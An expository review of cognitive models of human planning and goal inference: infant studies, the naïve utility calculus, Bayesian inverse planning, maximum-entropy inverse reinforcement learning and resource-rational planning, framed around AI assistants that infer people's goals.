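# Cognitive models of human planning and goal attribution in AI systems

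## How people read goals from actions

Cognitive models of planning describe mathematically how people choose actions to get what they want. Models of goal attribution describe how people infer someone's goal from that person's actions. Psychologists developed both to explain human thought. Researchers in AI and robotics have since adopted them because a machine needs some idea of what a person wants in order to help them well, and people seldom state their goals explicitly.

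A woman crosses her kitchen to the cupboard where she keeps the mugs, stops with one hand half raised, and turns back towards the table. An onlooker who notices a clean mug on the table will probably guess that she wanted a mug and has just remembered that one. The guess feels effortless, but it depends on assuming that she had a goal, that she would rather not open a cupboard for something she already has, and that her belief about where the mugs were changed along the way.

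A forward model predicts what a person will do, given their goals and beliefs. For example, it might predict that a woman who wants a mug and believes all the clean ones are in the cupboard will turn toward the cupboard. An inverse model starts from the action, in this case the turn, and infers the goals and beliefs behind it. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain to engineers why a system that works alongside people needs both. A kitchen robot with only a forward model could keep out of the woman's way once somebody had told it what she wanted, but people want different things, and what they want changes from one moment to the next. An inverse model usually includes a forward model, because working out which goal explains an action requires some idea of what the person would have done under each goal.

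The woman is also watching the robot, which further complicates things. People adjust to a machine according to their guess about how it works, and they may expect it to do the same for them. In one experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, participants steered across a grid towards a goal worth ten points, and some tiles on the way took away two points each. Some participants only did the task, while others also had to show an anonymous observer what the tiles were worth. An algorithm that inferred the tile values from people's routes made better estimates for the participants who were trying to show them.

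### Planning and inference in plain words

Planning problems are usually written as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in (where the woman is standing, where the mugs are, whether she is holding one), the actions available in each state, their effects, and the reward, positive or negative, that follows. Effects can be random, since a cupboard door might stick. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Solving an MDP means finding a rule that picks an action in every state to make the total reward over time as high as possible. A plain MDP assumes that the planner can see the whole state. The woman could not, or had forgotten part of it. Modellers handle such cases with a partially observable MDP, in which the planner acts on beliefs about the state.

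Going backwards takes probability. A prior is how likely the onlooker thinks an explanation is before seeing the telling action, and a posterior is how likely it is afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them: multiply each prior by the chance that the action would have happened under that explanation, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. With some invented numbers for the kitchen:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance that she would turn back | Prior × chance | Posterior |
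|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a mug, remembers on the way the one on the table | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Wants a mug, thinks they are all in the cupboard | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Is only stretching her legs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The forward model supplies the "chance" column, which largely determines the result here. The explanation that was most probable at the start ends up least probable, because a woman who thought the mugs were in the cupboard would almost certainly have opened it.

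People don't knowingly do this calculation. Psychologists have mostly studied infants to find out whether people do something like it without knowing, and how early in life it starts.

### Reaching hands and jumping balls

Infants cannot report what they think, so experimenters measure how long they look. They usually repeat one event until the infant loses interest, then change something. If the infant looks longer at one change than another, the experimenter infers that it was less expected. This inference is open to doubt because the infant may be responding to how new the change looks. In a preregistered meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found that infants look longer both at things that look new and at things that violate an expectation, and that the two effects are independent. A good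 experiment therefore has to separate them.

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a person repeatedly reaching for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) recounts that six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, even though they had already seen that arm movement. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead. This suggests that the infants who watched the hand saw the toy as the goal of the reach.

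Later work has made that reading less secure. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, pointed out that in Woodward's test the new toy always sat in the familiar place, so toy and place never varied separately. They showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations, and looking times did not differ reliably between them. Among the infants who had lost interest before the 20-trial limit, the four averages all fell between 5.3 and 5.8 seconds. Seven teams then analysed the same infants' pupil sizes by their own preferred methods. Two teams found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about what they had found. However, this was a modified replication in which the hand started between the toys instead of to one side, and each test event appeared once instead of three times. A further 32 infants had dropped out or given unusable data. Sirois and colleagues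 also list several studies that did obtain Woodward's effect with pointing, lifting and non-human agents. A study of 30 infants does not overturn those results, but the effect's disappearance under this modified design makes it weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

Eye movements made before an action ends fit less well with goal attribution than looking times measured afterward. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, nine-month-olds showed the same pattern of looking times after the event as in Woodward's study, but on the first test trial they tended to look ahead to the goal object's old location. A widely noticed study had reported that 11-month-olds look ahead to the correct object, but the multi-laboratory replication, *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), found that they anticipated the path rather than the goal. Infants may therefore be able to recognize that an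 action fits a goal badly after seeing it, but not to use the goal to predict the action. The evidence for a working forward model at this age is weaker than the evidence for some sort of goal attribution.

Woodward's logic also has a gap that no replication could close. Csibra (2003) objected in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that an infant might link a hand with a toy without thinking that the hand moved *in order to* get it. Csibra suggested testing for this understanding by checking whether the observer still expects the action when it is no longer needed.

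In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues used a cartoon to test how infants read goals from actions. A small ball moved up to an obstacle, went back, then jumped over it and touched a larger ball. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the obstacle, and the small ball either made the same jump or rolled straight across. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump. Infants in a control group, who had first seen the jumps with the obstacle behind the ball instead of in its way, showed no such difference. The design is strong because the jump was the familiar movement, so visual novelty should have drawn attention to the straight path.

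The result has held up reasonably well. *Teleological Stance*, a student thesis by Wik (2021), pooled 15 papers with 1,020 infants aged three to 15 months. The average effect was small (0.43 standard deviations) across 36 experimental conditions and indistinguishable from zero across 17 control conditions. Wik also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. Csibra's group found the effect at nine months but not at six. Liu and Spelke (2016) found it at six months, in three experiments with 60 infants, and reported that infants expected efficiency even from agents who had acted inefficiently before. This fits poorly with Wik's pooled control conditions, where infants appeared to stop expecting efficiency from an agent who had been inefficient. Findings conflict about whether the expectation depends on practice in infants too young to reach for things. *Knowing before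 doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2022) reviewed some studies in which it appeared only after infants had worn "sticky mittens" that let them pick up objects, and others in which it appeared without training.

Twelve-month-olds can also infer a goal they never see reached. In another of the group's animations, a big ball chased a small one that slipped through a narrow gap, and the big ball went around. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. The detour made sense only if the big ball was trying to catch the small one and could not fit through the gap.

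Researchers dispute whether "wanted" is the right word. In 1995 Gergely and colleagues credited infants with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. After criticism, Gergely and Csibra conceded that an infant need only relate an action, an end state and the physical surroundings, and check that the action is an efficient way to reach that end state in those surroundings. They named this the teleological stance. With it, an onlooker in the kitchen could conclude "she is after a mug" but not "she has remembered", which requires an idea of what is in her head.

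### The naïve utility calculus

Efficiency alone does not explain why an agent picks one goal over another, or why it sometimes stays put. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposed a more general principle. From infancy, they argue, people assume that others choose goals and actions to get the most reward for the least cost. The utility of a plan is

U = R − C,

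the reward of reaching the goal minus the cost of getting there, and an agent takes the plan with the highest utility, or does nothing if every plan comes out negative. A goal worth 5 that costs 3 to reach (utility 2) beats a goal worth 1 that costs 2 (utility −1), even though it is farther off. The calculus is "naïve" in the sense that it belongs to ordinary people's understanding of one another. Since agents can be ignorant or mistaken, what counts is the reward and cost they expect.

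The calculus predicts judgments that a simple tally of choices would get wrong. In one experiment, a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds said the puppet preferred crackers, although it had chosen each snack once and a tally would show no preference. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers best and a second liked both snacks equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that liked crackers best, although neither had tried. They inferred that it couldn't climb because it hadn't gone for the snack it preferred.

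*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with eighty infants. In the first, a cartoon agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium one. For a second character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The agent approached and refused each character equally often, so only the effort differed. Then both characters appeared at equal distance on flat ground. Infants looked longer when the agent went to the character it had worked less hard for, 28.4 seconds on average against 21.8. The next two experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and then with gaps in the floor, so that no single factor among height, path length and speed could explain all the results. The difference persisted, and over all three experiments infants looked for an average of 27.0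 seconds against 21.6.

Liu and colleagues wrote the inference as

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) · P(R, C).

On the right side of the equation, P(R, C) is the prior over the agent's rewards and costs, and P(A | C, R) is the probability that a planner with those rewards and costs would choose action A. The left side is the posterior. The calculation is the same as in the kitchen example, with rewards and costs as the hidden quantities. The model's planner favours better actions but doesn't always choose the best one, which later models formalise with the softmax choice rule. The researchers compared this model with simpler ones that tracked only cost, only reward, or particular visual cues, and only the full model fitted both their data and several earlier infant findings.

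A fit to group averages of looking time is fairly weak evidence about the underlying mental process, and another laboratory soon found limits to the account. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, reasoned that an infant who uses the whole calculus should expect an agent who likes bananas to take three over one. Their 24 ten-month-olds tended, if anything, to look longer when the agent took three, but this result is hard to interpret because three bananas were also visually new. The researchers then offered the agent two identical bananas, one behind a low wall and one behind a high wall. Infants should have looked longer when the agent needlessly jumped the high wall. A first group of 24 showed a weak hint of this, and a second group, tested without the sound effects, showed none.

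These null results are preliminary and come from small samples. They do not directly contradict Liu's experiments, but they do suggest a narrower ability. Infants may infer value from the effort an agent has spent without comparing all the options open to it. Or they may have decided that the agent had some reason to want that particular banana. This explanation would be consistent with the calculus, but it would also show how easily the calculus can accommodate results that seem to contradict it. Age probably matters too. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds did look longer when an agent took the more effortful of two ways to the same goal (10.3 seconds against 8.1). In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) kept the jumps physically identical and varied only the depth of the trench below. Thirteen-month-olds inferred that the agent preferred the goal it had risked more for,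 while ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently on the danger tasks. Children seem to develop the full calculus over the second year and beyond, from an earlier and more robust expectation that agents do not waste effort.

### Rational people, and people whom others treat as rational

These experiments test what observers assume about other people's rationality, not whether people are rational. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues state that their calculus describes people's intuitive theory of behaviour, and that utility theory fails to predict actual behaviour in many economic settings. They compare this intuitive theory to intuitive physics, which is wrong in detail but good enough for catching a ball.

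The assumption that people act rationally is false, as Ho and Griffiths say flatly. Beginning in the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented how people's choices break the axioms of rational decision. Engineers keep the assumption because, once the rewards are specified, it yields a prediction for any new situation. A catalogue of biases is more accurate where it applies, but it gives little guidance about which bias will prevail in an unfamiliar setting. More data improves predictions. In a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles, with 90 pairs to learn from, psychologists' models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network free of psychological assumptions beat every existing theory, though a mixture of the classic theories matched it and learned much faster. Those results cover choices between gambles, however,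 not everyday tasks such as those in a kitchen. Another response, resource rationality, also applies to new situations, but it includes the time and effort of thinking in what a rational person weighs.

Observers do not apply the assumption to everything they see. A movement that is a poor means to a goal is evidence against that goal, but people everywhere also watch dance and ritual, which, as Schachner and Carey (2013) note, seem inefficient as a means to anything. The calculus can account for them by treating the movement as its own reward. That would let observers explain almost any behaviour, so Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people by default look first for costly actions and rewarding outcomes, and turn to other explanations only when that fails.

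Because of this distinction, the designer of an assistant needs different models for different predictions. Predicting what the woman in the kitchen will do next requires a model of how she actually behaves, including her memory lapses. The assistant also needs the naïve utility calculus, or something close to it, to predict how she will interpret its movements. The calculus can be the right model for this purpose even where it is wrong about how people behave. For example, if the robot takes a long way round the table for a reason unrelated to any obstacle, she will still look for whatever it was avoiding.

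## Inferring a goal by running a planner backwards

The kitchen example used invented numbers for the chance that the woman would turn back under each explanation. Inverse planning calculates those numbers. An observer, or a program standing in for one, lists the goals the person might have and, for each one, works out how good each available action would be. It then converts those values into the probability of each action and applies Bayes' rule to what the person did. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) showed that an early version reproduced the general pattern of several findings from infant studies and fitted the predictions adults made in a new experiment.

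### From action values to a posterior

A planner with goal g assigns a value, Q_g(s, a), to every action a in every state s. This value is the expected total reward from taking a in s and then acting as well as possible. If the only rewards are penalties, Q_g(s, a) is minus the smallest total penalty of any route that begins with a.

The softmax choice rule turns values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′)).

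The sum runs over all actions available in that state, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the planner picks the better action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. In between, an action worth one unit more than another is e^β times as likely, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Allowing for mistakes matters because a planner that never erred would give any detour on the way to a goal a probability of zero, and a single detour would then rule out that goal permanently. Roboticists call this assumption Boltzmann rationality. *LESS is More* (2020) lists its successes in mobile robots, self-driving cars and robotic manipulation.

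Bayes' rule then combines the prior for each goal with the probability of every action seen so far:

P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · P(a_T | s_T, g).

Current AI research still uses these two formulas, though the notation varies. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) puts a minus sign in the softmax exponent because its Q stands for a cost.

Suppose that a person is standing on an open grid, with goal A four steps to the east and goal B four steps to the north. They can move in four directions, each step costs 1, and they step east. For someone heading to A, that step begins a route of four steps, so its value is −4. For someone heading to B, the cheapest route that begins with a step east takes six steps, so its value is −6. With equal priors:

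| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of stepping east | −4 | −6 |
| Chance of stepping east, β = 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Posterior, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Chance of stepping east, β = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Posterior, β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With β = 1, the odds for A are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Only the difference between the two values matters here, because each goal has one good direction and three bad ones, so the sums in the two denominators are equal. Halving β reduces the odds to e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. The same step is therefore strong or moderate evidence depending on how reliable the observer assumes people are.

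A second step east is stronger evidence than the first. From the new square, someone bound for B would have two equally good moves, north and back west, so the chance that they go further east drops to 0.06. Someone bound for A would still go east with probability 0.71. With β = 1, the posterior for A after two steps is 0.99.

### Testing the model in mazes

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether adults infer goals this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The grid had three possible goals, with A and B in the right-hand corners and C in a place that varied. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 clips paused before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

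The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning that shared a planner but differed in the prior over goals. In the fixed-goal model, the alien pursues one goal until it reaches it, and any detour is noise. In the changing-goal model, the alien may switch goals after any move, with probability γ. In the subgoal model, it may have a place to visit on the way to its goal. The researchers compared these models with a heuristic that uses only the last move and treats whatever the alien just moved towards as its probable goal.

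The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers repeatedly fitted the parameters on some trials and measured the correlation on the others, to keep the more flexible models from gaining an unfair advantage.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal at this moment | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier moment | Experiment 3: future path |
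|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-move heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In experiment 1, the changing-goal model scored 0.97 and the heuristic 0.96, a difference that is statistically significant but looks negligible. The two have to agree on most clips, because an alien that walks straight to A is both moving towards A and taking the shortest path there. They differ on some of the clips with a gap in the wall, such as when the alien has gone around the wall although the gap was the shorter way to B. Just past the wall, its latest move fits A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The heuristic considers only the last move, so it rated A and B about equally likely.

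When the alien's next move was clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once. The heuristic predicted this switch, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier detour, and the subgoal model shifted only weakly. Only the changing-goal model matched participants at both moments. All of the heuristic's large errors occurred in the gap trials, so the small difference in overall correlation reflects a real difference in how people use the path.

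This difference is narrower than it may seem, though. Baker and colleagues built the heuristic by setting γ to 1 in the changing-goal model, which lets the alien pick a new goal after every move. The heuristic therefore still relies on a planner to work out which goal the last move served. The gap trials show that people add up evidence along the whole path, but they can't show that people need a planner, because that would require comparison with a competing model that doesn't use one.

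Experiment 2 used another 16 participants and 95 clips. Each clip showed the whole path and then marked an earlier point on it, and participants rated which goal the alien had in mind at that point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point on a path, so they did badly. The changing-goal model fitted best when the alien was assumed to be less reliable than in experiment 1 (β of 0.5 instead of 2) and to change goals more readily. The instructions may be partly responsible, since participants were told that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go."

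In experiment 3, 23 participants watched the same alien reach a goal up to four times, then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. They expected the indirect route if earlier paths had gone out of the way to pass through a particular square, and expected it more strongly when the detour was longer or more of the paths shared it. They didn't infer an intermediate stop when the path bent to avoid a wall. The subgoal model reproduced this pattern. A subgoal could explain any deviation in a path, but subgoals have a lower prior probability, so one becomes likely only when a simple goal would leave too much of the path to be explained by chance. The changing-goal model treated the detours as arbitrary changes of goal and so predicted more arbitrary changes.

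Baker and colleagues calculated how probable the aliens' paths were under each model, without using participants' ratings. The changing-goal model explained the paths best in experiments 1 and 2, and the subgoal model did in experiment 3. In each experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched participants' ratings, which partly answers the objection that one of the three priors was bound to fit. Participants may have been working out what sort of goals these aliens had as they went along.

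### Adding beliefs, and goals about other people

The maze models assume that the alien can see everything, so they do not apply to the woman in the kitchen. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) replaced the MDP with a partially observable one and tested it on a story about lunch.

Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spaces on a campus. A student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near space. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far space, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had believed the Mexican truck might be there. The Mexican truck is not in the scene, so a model that considers only visible objects as possible goals could not reach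 this conclusion.

For a single action, the model's inference has the form

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) · P(new belief | percept, old belief) · P(percept | situation) · P(old belief, desires, situation).

The first factor on the right is the softmax planner, the second is how the student updates his belief after looking, the third is what he can see from where he stands, and the last is the prior. The model infers beliefs and desires together because different combinations of them can explain the same walk. A student who walks past the Korean truck might be hoping for Mexican food, or he might prefer Lebanese food and be sure that the Lebanese truck is around the corner.

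Sixteen participants rated desires and beliefs in 73 versions of the story. A further 176 did a harder task in which they saw only someone's path and had to work out which food carts stood where. The researchers also tested two cut-down models, one in which the agent already knows where everything is and one in which walking costs nothing. A third alternative had no planner and predicted ratings directly from movement towards or away from each place. The correlations with people's ratings were:

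| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues, no planner | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model did as well as the full model on beliefs but was clearly worse on desires and hidden carts. Even on beliefs, its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, while people's ratings were more spread out. It also needed ten fitted weights in the first task and 48 in the second. These results are better evidence for a planner than the maze experiments gave, because here the competing model had no planner at all.

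The figure of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. The 73 versions fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and coming back. The model predicted the differences between types very well, but within a type its predictions for desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). For beliefs, it captured some of the variation within types. The researchers had also dropped five other versions because the behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret rational action, but it excludes the cases that would test the model most.

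Goals can also concern other people's goals. In Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), a large agent and a small one move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wants to reach one of them. The large agent might want the same sort of thing, or might want to help or hinder the small one. The model defines its social reward as

R(large) = ρ · E[R(small)] − cost of own action,

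where E[R(small)] is the reward the large agent expects the small one to get. A positive ρ makes it a helper and a negative ρ a hinderer. This definition doesn't mention any particular behaviour, so pushing the small agent to its goal, shifting a boulder out of its way and stepping aside can all count as helping.

Twenty adults judged 96 clips. Inverse planning correlated with their judgments at 0.83, against 0.77 for a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance to each object and how it was changing. The cue model was slightly better at identifying whether the large agent wanted the flower or the tree, but much worse at distinguishing helping from hindering. Its correlation fell to 0.42 when Ullman and colleagues fitted it to clips without boulders and tested it on clips with them, and to 0.36 when they did the reverse. They did not report the same test for inverse planning, though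 it has fewer parameters to adjust to a particular maze.

In one clip, the large agent gives the small agent a single push towards a flower it has almost reached. People saw this as clear evidence of helping, but the inverse planning model did not treat it as such, because the small agent was about to get there anyway and pushing it took effort. People apparently give credit for a helpful gesture even when it achieves little. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends inverse planning to people who have a relationship with each other.

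### Learning rewards from many journeys

Inverse planning as described so far chooses from a list of goals and assumes that the observer knows the penalty for each action. Inverse reinforcement learning is the more general problem of recovering rewards from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds good actions for given rewards, by looking for rewards that would make the observed actions good ones. The problem has no unique answer, if only because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal.

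In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred drivers' route preferences from records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and gave each feature a weight. A route's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's routes contain, on average, the same amount of each feature as the drivers' routes. If the model's routes include too many miles on small roads, the algorithm lowers the weight for that feature and repeats the comparison.

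Many different probability distributions over routes would pass that test. The principle of maximum entropy picks the least committed of them, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. It has the form

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f is the list of the route's features, θ the list of weights, and Z the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the softmax choice rule again, applied to whole routes. There is no separate β because the size of the weights does its work: doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. The derivation also gives the rule a justification that owes nothing to psychology. The exponential form follows from matching the data while assuming as little else as possible.

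Applying the rule to whole routes instead of single steps can change the answer. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. The step-by-step rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again where the shared road divides, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The whole-route rule gives all three routes a third each.

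The same thing happens in the grid example. If the person steps east and then north, they are four steps from both A and B, so the evidence should favor neither goal. With β = 1, the step-by-step rule still gives A a posterior of 0.62. Someone heading for B had two equally good moves at the second square, north and west, which split the probability, so the step north counted less for B than the step east had for A. The whole-route rule gives the two goals equal posteriors, because every route onward to A has a mirror image of the same length to B.

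On real journeys the difference was modest. The researchers fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The most likely route under the whole-route model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The whole-route and step-by-step models are both in use, and a value of β fitted with one may not suit the other.

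### How much the evidence can bear

The alien and food-truck tasks use tiny grids, and the participants were mostly adults from a laboratory's subject pool or a crowdsourcing website. In 2009 Baker and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether their findings would generalize beyond such tasks. The taxi data come from real life, but they test whether the choice rule predicts what drivers do, not whether it matches what an onlooker would infer. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct answer so far. It gives the planner two hands and a world with gravity, so a good plan might be to pull out one block so that those resting on it drop into place. Sixty participants saw someone begin to rearrange building blocks and judged which of two structures the person was trying to make, or saw the finished structure and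 judged which of two first moves had led to it.

Across 17 problems, the model's preferences correlated with people's at 0.88. It did better than measures of how far the blocks had to move, the same planner without physics, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0, which was more than a year old by then. In further experiments, it predicted whether people expected the builder to use one hand or two (0.93) and how difficult they thought an obstacle course would be (0.91). Participants also answered faster when the model found a larger difference between the options. Shah and colleagues used an exponential rule over whole plans that favored movements requiring less energy, so the same basic method works for bodies as well as dots. But the builder still had only two possible goals, both supplied by the researchers.

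That limitation applies to nearly all this work. The posterior is divided only among the goals on the list, so if the person on the grid was really heading to a bench in the south-east, the calculation would still give A a probability of 0.88, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. The list can be long. In experiment 3 of the maze study, the subgoal model allowed any square to be a goal or a stop along the way. But no program can list everything someone might want in a kitchen. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates goal inference within a known set of hypotheses from inference that has to go beyond it.

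Training a neural network to guess goals directly would avoid writing a list by hand, but *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) warns that such networks may solve the test through shortcuts, without understanding beliefs and goals. As its title suggests, it keeps inverse planning and adds a language model. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) also combines language with models of rational agents.

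The fitted parameters call for more caution than they usually get. Baker and colleagues chose β to match participants' ratings, and in the maze study the best value for the winning model ranged from 0.5 in experiment 2 to 5 in experiment 3. However, they tested the models on trials left out of the fitting, and a wide range of values around the best one did almost as well. Ullman and colleagues took their β of 2 from earlier work instead of fitting a new one. This evidence shows that the correlations are not an artefact of tuning, but it doesn't establish β as a fixed property of people that an engineer could look up.

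Correlations also measure only whether a model's numbers rise and fall with people's, not whether they are the right size. A model could correlate almost perfectly with human judgments and still be far too confident. This matters more for an assistant than for a psychologist. An assistant that acts once it is 80% sure would act after the first step east with β = 1, but wait with β = 0.5. A model can also agree with human observers and be wrong. Most of these experiments used animations in which no one had an actual goal, and compared the model only with what people thought.

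Finally, inverse planning requires a separate plan for every goal on the list. This is trivial in a small maze, where solving the MDP once for a goal gives the value of every action in every square. But exact planning is intractable in general when the agent acts on beliefs. For the hidden food carts, the model needed a plan for each of 24 possible arrangements and each belief the agent might have started with. Baker and colleagues reply that the model describes the problem people solve, not the steps they take to solve it. Observers might, for example, guess the agent's beliefs, infer its desires, and then revise the beliefs. They might also reuse the mental processes they use to plan their own actions, a possibility the 2009 paper leaves open.

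By 2017, approximate methods could handle partially observable problems with millions of states. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) simplifies a belief into separate probabilities for each object's location. If ten objects could each be in ten places, this takes 100 numbers instead of the ten billion needed to cover every combination of locations.

Faster algorithms make the inference practical, but they don't make its planner more human-like. The softmax planner computes the exact value of every action and then sometimes picks a worse one at random. A person who looks only a few moves ahead makes different mistakes, such as missing the same long but better route every time, and no setting of β reproduces them.

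## How people plan with limited time, memory and attention

The number of possible plans soon becomes too large for anyone to compare them all. With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N sequences. Two options at each of eight steps give 256 sequences, and thirty options at each of four steps, roughly what a chess player faces, give 810,000. In most real situations, people have neither the time nor the memory to work out the exact values that the softmax planner uses, so they leave things out, and their mistakes depend on what they leave out.

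### The cost of thinking

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding must suit the limits of the mind as well as the structure of the world. He suggested that it is often rational to "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, they may take it without looking at the remaining five.

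"Bounded rationality", the usual name for this idea, rules out very little by itself. Countless ways of thinking fit within human limits, and many of them are bad. AI researchers who worked on machines with limited hardware arrived at a stricter standard, bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply it to people. For a single decision, the best way of thinking is

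h* = argmax_h ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] ).

Here h is any procedure the person's brain can carry out, u(result) is how good the outcome is, and the cost is the time and mental effort the procedure takes, valued at what the person could otherwise have done with them. "Argmax" picks the procedure with the largest difference. Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people use h*, or something close to it.

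Taken literally, the formula would require people to find h*, which would take far more thought than the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths reply that nobody has to do this on the spot, because people mostly rely on simple rules that evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced. These processes are limited too, so Lieder and Griffiths don't expect the rules to be perfect. It also follows that the rules should suit the situations people have met most often, which may be quite unlike a game they have just learned in a laboratory.

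### Planning as a choice of computations

Suppose that one box holds 5 for certain and another holds either 0 or 8, with equal chance. Someone who has to choose blind should take the 5, because the other box is worth only 4 on average. Someone who can look into the second box first will take the 8 if it is there and fall back on the 5 if it isn't. Their expected result is

½ · 8 + ½ · 5 = 6.5.

Looking raises the expected reward from 5 to 6.5, so it is worthwhile only if the money, time or mental effort it takes is less than 1.5, measured in the same units as the reward.

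How much looking is worth also depends on the certain option:

| Certain option | Best expected result without looking | Expected result with looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Looking is worth most when the two boxes seem equally good, and nothing when no discovery could change the choice.

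Planning usually involves many such looks, and what one reveals affects whether the next is worthwhile. Researchers therefore describe thinking as its own "metalevel" MDP. Its states are what the planner knows so far. Its actions are computations, such as working out what a future step would bring, and one action that ends the thinking. Every computation carries a penalty, and stopping earns the expected value of the best plan found so far. In the box example, stopping at once is worth 5 and looking is worth 6.5 minus its penalty. As Ho and Griffiths point out, a modeller who uses this formulation must state which mental resources are limited.

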